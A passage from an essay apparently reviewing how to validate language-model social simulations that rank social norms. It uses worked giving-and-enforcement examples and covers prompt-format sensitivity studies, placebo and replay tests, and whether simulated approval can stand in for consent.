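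Readers can't detect this problem from an overall faithfulness rate. Suppose 20 caring agents keep their units and 20 self-interested agents give theirs. Forty agents now act against their profiles, but voluntary giving still raises 100 units and the ranking is correct. In the last row of the table, only 30 agents act against their profiles, but the ranking is wrong. Whether the ranking is correct depends on which agents depart from their profiles, and in which direction. Atif and colleagues' finding that fewer than half of their agents were strictly faithful is a reason for caution, but readers can't tell from it which norm a simulation would wrongly favour.

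In the example, enforcement comes out ahead only if fewer than 40% of the self-interested agents give when no rule requires it. A researcher can measure that rate before comparing any norms. This check is especially important because models' trouble with self-enhancement suggests that the agents will often err by giving too much.

### The people and the surroundings

A simulation whose agents follow their assigned values perfectly would still rank norm systems wrongly if it had the wrong number of each kind of agent. With 70 caring agents instead of 50, voluntary giving raises 140 units and ties with enforcement.

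A simulation must match how much people's behavior varies as well as its average, because model agents tend to vary less than people. Most of the studies in a review by Adornetto and colleagues, cited in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), found this. The difference could make a simulation greatly exaggerate the benefit of raising a fine. Suppose the fine needed to make a self-interested person give varies evenly between 0 and 10 units, while every self-interested agent gives once the fine reaches 5. Raising the fine from 4 to 6 would increase compliance from 40% to 60% among the people, but from zero to 100% among the agents.

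It also matters which people hold which values. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, point out that a researcher can match a population's age, income and ideology separately and still produce implausible combinations. In a fishing town where the boat owners care most about power, a quota meets resistance from the people best able to break it. If the program assigns boats and values independently, much of that resistance disappears.

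Li and Tao's main argument is that the environment matters because people's behaviour often depends less on what others tell them than on what institutions permit, reward and make visible. But a simulation may represent a norm only as a sentence in the prompt. A real quota works through licences, inspections and fines. If the program contains none of these, the agents can respond only to the wording, and the simulation may miss a real effect or produce a false one.

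Putting a rule in every prompt also means that every agent has read it. Li and Tao warn against confusing the existence of information with people's awareness of it. In the giving example, suppose that self-interested agents keep their units if they haven't heard of the rule. If 60% of them have heard of it, 80 agents give, and enforcement yields 160 units minus its cost of 60, which equals the 100 units from voluntary giving. If fewer have heard of it, enforcement does worse than voluntary giving, even though all the agents are faithful. The cost of 60 is also an assumption. If it were 30, enforcement would still yield more than voluntary giving with 30 unfaithful agents, 170 units compared with 160.

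Finally, researchers should choose what to measure before they run the comparison and see which norm each measure favours. The size of the fund, minus the cost of enforcement, is a reasonable measure if the observer cares about the people who receive the money. It is a poor measure of benevolence because it also counts gifts made to avoid punishment. An observer who counted only willing gifts would get 100 units under either norm and would regard the money spent on enforcement as wasted. CIVA's indicators ranked the same communities differently, which shows how easily the choice of measure can decide the result.

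### When the layout of a prompt changes the result

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested stability in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. They had two agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Every persona described a strategic, payoff-maximising player, but they wrote the description as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. They ran each version 30 times.

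On GPT-5.2 (December 2025), agents with the bullet list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents with the paragraph. The largest effect of format was about 77 points on Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025), 36 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), and 1 point on DeepSeek V3.2 (December 2025). A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that format made almost no difference.

Other changes mattered less. Describing the game in moral terms raised cooperation, but changing how the agents saw the record of earlier rounds made little difference. This pattern seems hard to predict without running the tests.

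These figures measure how much agents cooperate, and Ye and colleagues didn't compare norms. A ranking of norms can stay the same even if the level of cooperation changes under every norm. In the giving example, five or ten extra givers would leave enforcement ahead. But if a new layout made self-interested agents 76 percentage points more likely to give, about 38 of the 50 would give, more than the 20 needed for a tie.

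Chance can also reverse a ranking. Suppose each self-interested agent has a 30% probability of giving. On average, 15 give and enforcement does better, but voluntary giving does better in about one run in 20. At 38%, it does so in about a third of runs. The closer two norms' average results are, the more runs a researcher needs to rank them reliably.

A change in the ranking can be informative when it results from a change in social conditions. Ye and colleagues distinguish such changes from changes to the way the program presents those conditions. If a quota helps when fish are scarce and harms when they are plentiful, a policymaker learns when to use it, and Ye and colleagues would call the claim that it helps limited in scope. They would call the claim sensitive to the implementation if the quota helped when the villagers' profiles were written as paragraphs but harmed when they were bullet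 lists, a result that wouldn't help the policymaker decide when to use it.

A basic check of this kind is affordable. Testing every combination of two norms, three models and three wordings with 20 seeds each would take 360 runs. At CIVA's cost of roughly $12 a run, the total would be about $4,300.

### The case against treating simulations as evidence

Few researchers had made such checks when Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed the field in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*. They searched a bibliographic database in March 2025, followed up references, and kept 35 papers in which language-model agents interact and are meant to reproduce human social behaviour. They recorded how each paper supported its claim that the simulation resembled the real world.

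Fifteen of the papers relied only on subjective assessments, such as whether the agents seemed believable, and 22 used these as their main evidence. Some of the judges were language models. About half the papers included some objective comparison with an outside source, such as social media data or the results of an experiment with people. Most reported a single run, which Larooij and Törnberg liken to drawing general conclusions from one case study.

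They also ask whether the evidence fits the model's purpose. A simulation built to test a new social media algorithm might show that its agents write like real users, but it would be more relevant to show that they share posts and form ties as people do. Similarly, a norm simulation gains little from showing that its residents sound natural when they complain about a fine. It needs evidence that they pay or evade the fine about as often as people would.

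Larooij and Törnberg's most serious objection is that such simulations, as they stand, appear to offer neither theoretical insights nor empirical findings. A simple model can be useful even if it is unrealistic. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is famous because its few rules let readers see how individual preferences about neighbours can divide a whole city. More complex models can be useful if they are realistic and match data. A language-model society is too complicated for researchers to explain its results and, so far, too poorly tested to be trusted as a copy of reality.

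That verdict is harsher than the evidence requires. The review covers papers up to early 2025, one person classified them, and the complaint about single runs doesn't apply to most of the studies in the table above. The complaint about missing human data still holds, since only ProSim among those studies compared its agents' choices with those of people in the same situations. The field has also grown faster than its standards for validation. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) found 4,200 Google Scholar results for "LLM social simulation" from the first three months of 2026, though many of these may not be simulations. It describes validation as heavily under-addressed.

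Better models won't necessarily remove these objections. Li and Tao argue that even sufficiently human-like agents would behave misleadingly in a badly specified environment, so human-likeness alone wouldn't guarantee a realistic society. They also address the worry that explicit rules leave the agents merely narrating what the program has already decided. They accept that there is a tension, but argue that leaving the rules out only moves the researcher's assumptions into the prompts, where they are harder to inspect. Montes and Sierra's transparent tax society supports this argument.

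### Uses that need less proof

How serious these gaps are depends on what the simulation is for. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) defines such simulations as a way to generate accurate, verifiable data that researchers can use as if it came from human subjects. That is a high standard, and several worthwhile uses don't need to meet it.

A simulation has to show the least when it is used to look for flaws in a proposed rule. It needs to turn up a loophole only once, because people can then check it by reading the rule. Rehm's agents approved an exile law far more often when the ballot didn't name the victim. Someone drafting rules for a real cooperative could therefore require ballots to state who would lose their membership. The warning does little harm if it turns out to be irrelevant. A hundred runs without trouble are much weaker evidence that a rule is sound,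 since the agents may all have overlooked the same loophole.

Exploring mechanisms requires somewhat more. A simulation can show that a process can produce an outcome, but the same outcome may have other causes in real life. In Gupta and colleagues' lake, for instance, some altruistic villagers fished too little and starved. This suggests one way restraint can backfire, but doesn't imply that it often does. The researcher still has to show that restraint caused the deaths, for example by making the same villagers fish more and changing nothing else. Larooij and Törnberg themselves suggest that language-model simulations may be most useful at this early stage of developing theories.

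Ranking norms seems easier than predicting their effects, since errors that affect all the options equally cancel out. If agents are too generous by the same amount under two voluntary schemes, the better scheme will still rank first. But norms often differ in whose behaviour they constrain, so an error in one group's behaviour will often favour one norm over another. In the giving example, the agents' excessive generosity raised the voluntary total and left the enforced total unchanged.

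Ye and colleagues would require modest checks when a simulation is used to generate hypotheses, stronger ones when it is used to support a claim about mechanisms, and the strongest when it is used to assess a policy. They also address the objection that surveys and laboratory experiments are sensitive to wording and sampling too. They reply that those fields have developed standard ways to deal with the problem, and that simulations need their own.

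### Placebos, replays and simple rivals

A researcher can test whether value profiles affect behaviour by redistributing them at random among the agents, which keep their names, jobs and possessions. Suppose that before the shuffle 45 of the 50 caring agents and 15 of the 50 self-interested ones give voluntarily, a gap of 60 percentage points. If the profiles cause this gap, there should be a gap of about 60 points after the shuffle between the agents that now have caring profiles and those that now have self-interested ones. If the gap instead remains between the original two groups, something else in their prompts is responsible, such as their jobs.

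Placebos test whether any added text would have had the same effect. A placebo profile resembles a value profile in length and tone but describes something irrelevant, such as taste in music. Agents that receive it should behave like agents with no profile. A placebo norm could require agents to wear a blue badge while deciding whether to give. If giving rises as much as it does under a real norm, the agents are responding to the presence of a rule and not to its content. This would be a useful check on ProSim, where enforcement raised willingness most consistently. Li and Tao recommend negative controls in general, along with removing one mechanism at a time and repeating the comparison with reworded prompts.

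A more demanding test is to replay a past policy with a known result. The researcher builds the population from data collected before the policy began, runs the simulation with and without it, and compares the simulated change with the real one in both direction and size. Larooij and Törnberg cite a simulation by Yang and colleagues (2024) that reproduced the herd effect on Reddit, where early votes on a comment influence later ones. The effect was stronger among the agents than among people, so checking only whether it occurred would have missed the difference.

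The set of policies should include some that failed, because otherwise a simulation that predicted success for every policy would pass. A simulation that guessed at random would get the direction right for five out of five policies about 3% of the time, so a single successful replay is weak evidence.

Famous policies make poor tests because the model may recall their outcomes from its training data, the same problem that affected the simulated trust ratings. Larooij and Törnberg call this data leakage. Researchers can reduce the risk by using obscure local policies or ones that took effect after the model's training data ends. Publishing the simulation's prediction before a new policy begins is even better, because nobody, including the researcher, can know the outcome yet.

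Replays can't cover everything that researchers want to simulate. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) distinguishes reproducing known effects from simulating new phenomena, and notes that new phenomena often have no benchmark data or human baseline. A simulation that correctly reproduced the effects of five changes in fishing quotas would be more credible about a sixth, but much less credible about abolishing private boats, because that would change what the fishers have to lose.

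Finally, researchers can compare the language-model society with a simple rule-based one. In the giving example, the rules could be that caring agents always give and self-interested agents give only when the expected fine exceeds 2 units. If both societies rank the norms in the same order, the language model has added nothing to the ranking, although its output may include reasons for that order. If the rankings differ, researchers can look for the agents whose behaviour caused the difference and ask whether people would behave that way.

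Agreement between the simple model and the language-model society doesn't prove that either is right, because the simple model may be wrong too. The simple model is useful mainly because it costs almost nothing to run. A researcher could vary the share of caring agents, the fine and the cost of enforcement across thousands of combinations, find where the ranking is close, and save the expensive language-model runs for those cases. In a replay, the language-model society should also have to outperform the simple model, or there is little reason to pay for it.

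### Prediction and judgement

Even a simulation that passed every test would only predict a norm's effects, not establish whether a society should adopt it. Researchers can easily confuse these two questions when they measure how well a norm fits the values of the society's members.

In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) propose the idea of value-norm equilibrium for societies made up of people, organisations and the artificial agents that act for them. A society is in this equilibrium when its norms align with its members' values, so that members can follow both at the same time. A serious mismatch can lead to widespread violations of the norms and distrust of institutions. The paper sets out a research agenda, so nobody has yet shown that its proposed measures work.

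The idea improves on counting violations. Members may comply because they have come to share the norm's purpose or because they fear punishment, and Ajmeri and colleagues point out that existing measures don't distinguish between the two. In the giving example, compliance is 100% under enforcement, but half the members would stop giving if the inspectors left.

A norm can fit the values of most of a society's members and still be unjust. Suppose 90 of a village's 100 residents put tradition first and support a rule that bars the other ten, all recent arrivals, from fishing in the lake. Few people break the rule, and the fish recover. A simulation could predict all this correctly, but it couldn't determine whether the newcomers have a right to fish there. Ajmeri and colleagues want measures that take account of minority values. Such measures would make the newcomers' objection visible, but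 someone would still have to decide how much weight it deserves.

A society can also reach equilibrium in two ways. It can revise its norms to suit its members, or its members can change their priorities. Ajmeri and colleagues discuss both and describe a threshold beyond which living under a norm permanently changes people's values. If the ten newcomers eventually accepted their exclusion, the village would be closer to equilibrium, but the rule would be no fairer. In a simulation, a researcher can produce the same acceptance in seconds by editing the newcomers' prompts.

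Conversely, a norm may be right even if it conflicts with what most people currently value, such as a ban on discrimination in a prejudiced town. Ajmeri and colleagues say that near-equilibrium may be enough and that rebellion and disobedience can be desirable.

Approval by simulated citizens is not the same as consent. If agents built from a town's survey answers vote 80 to 20 for a new tax, the result is at best a forecast of how the residents would vote. People have to give consent themselves, and they can refuse it, attach conditions or change their minds. A landlord who can predict perfectly that a tenant would let him in still has to ask. The residents may also have reasons that no survey recorded, and only they will have to pay the tax. A town council could still use the simulated vote to find out which residents are likely to object, and speak to them before it drafts the rule.
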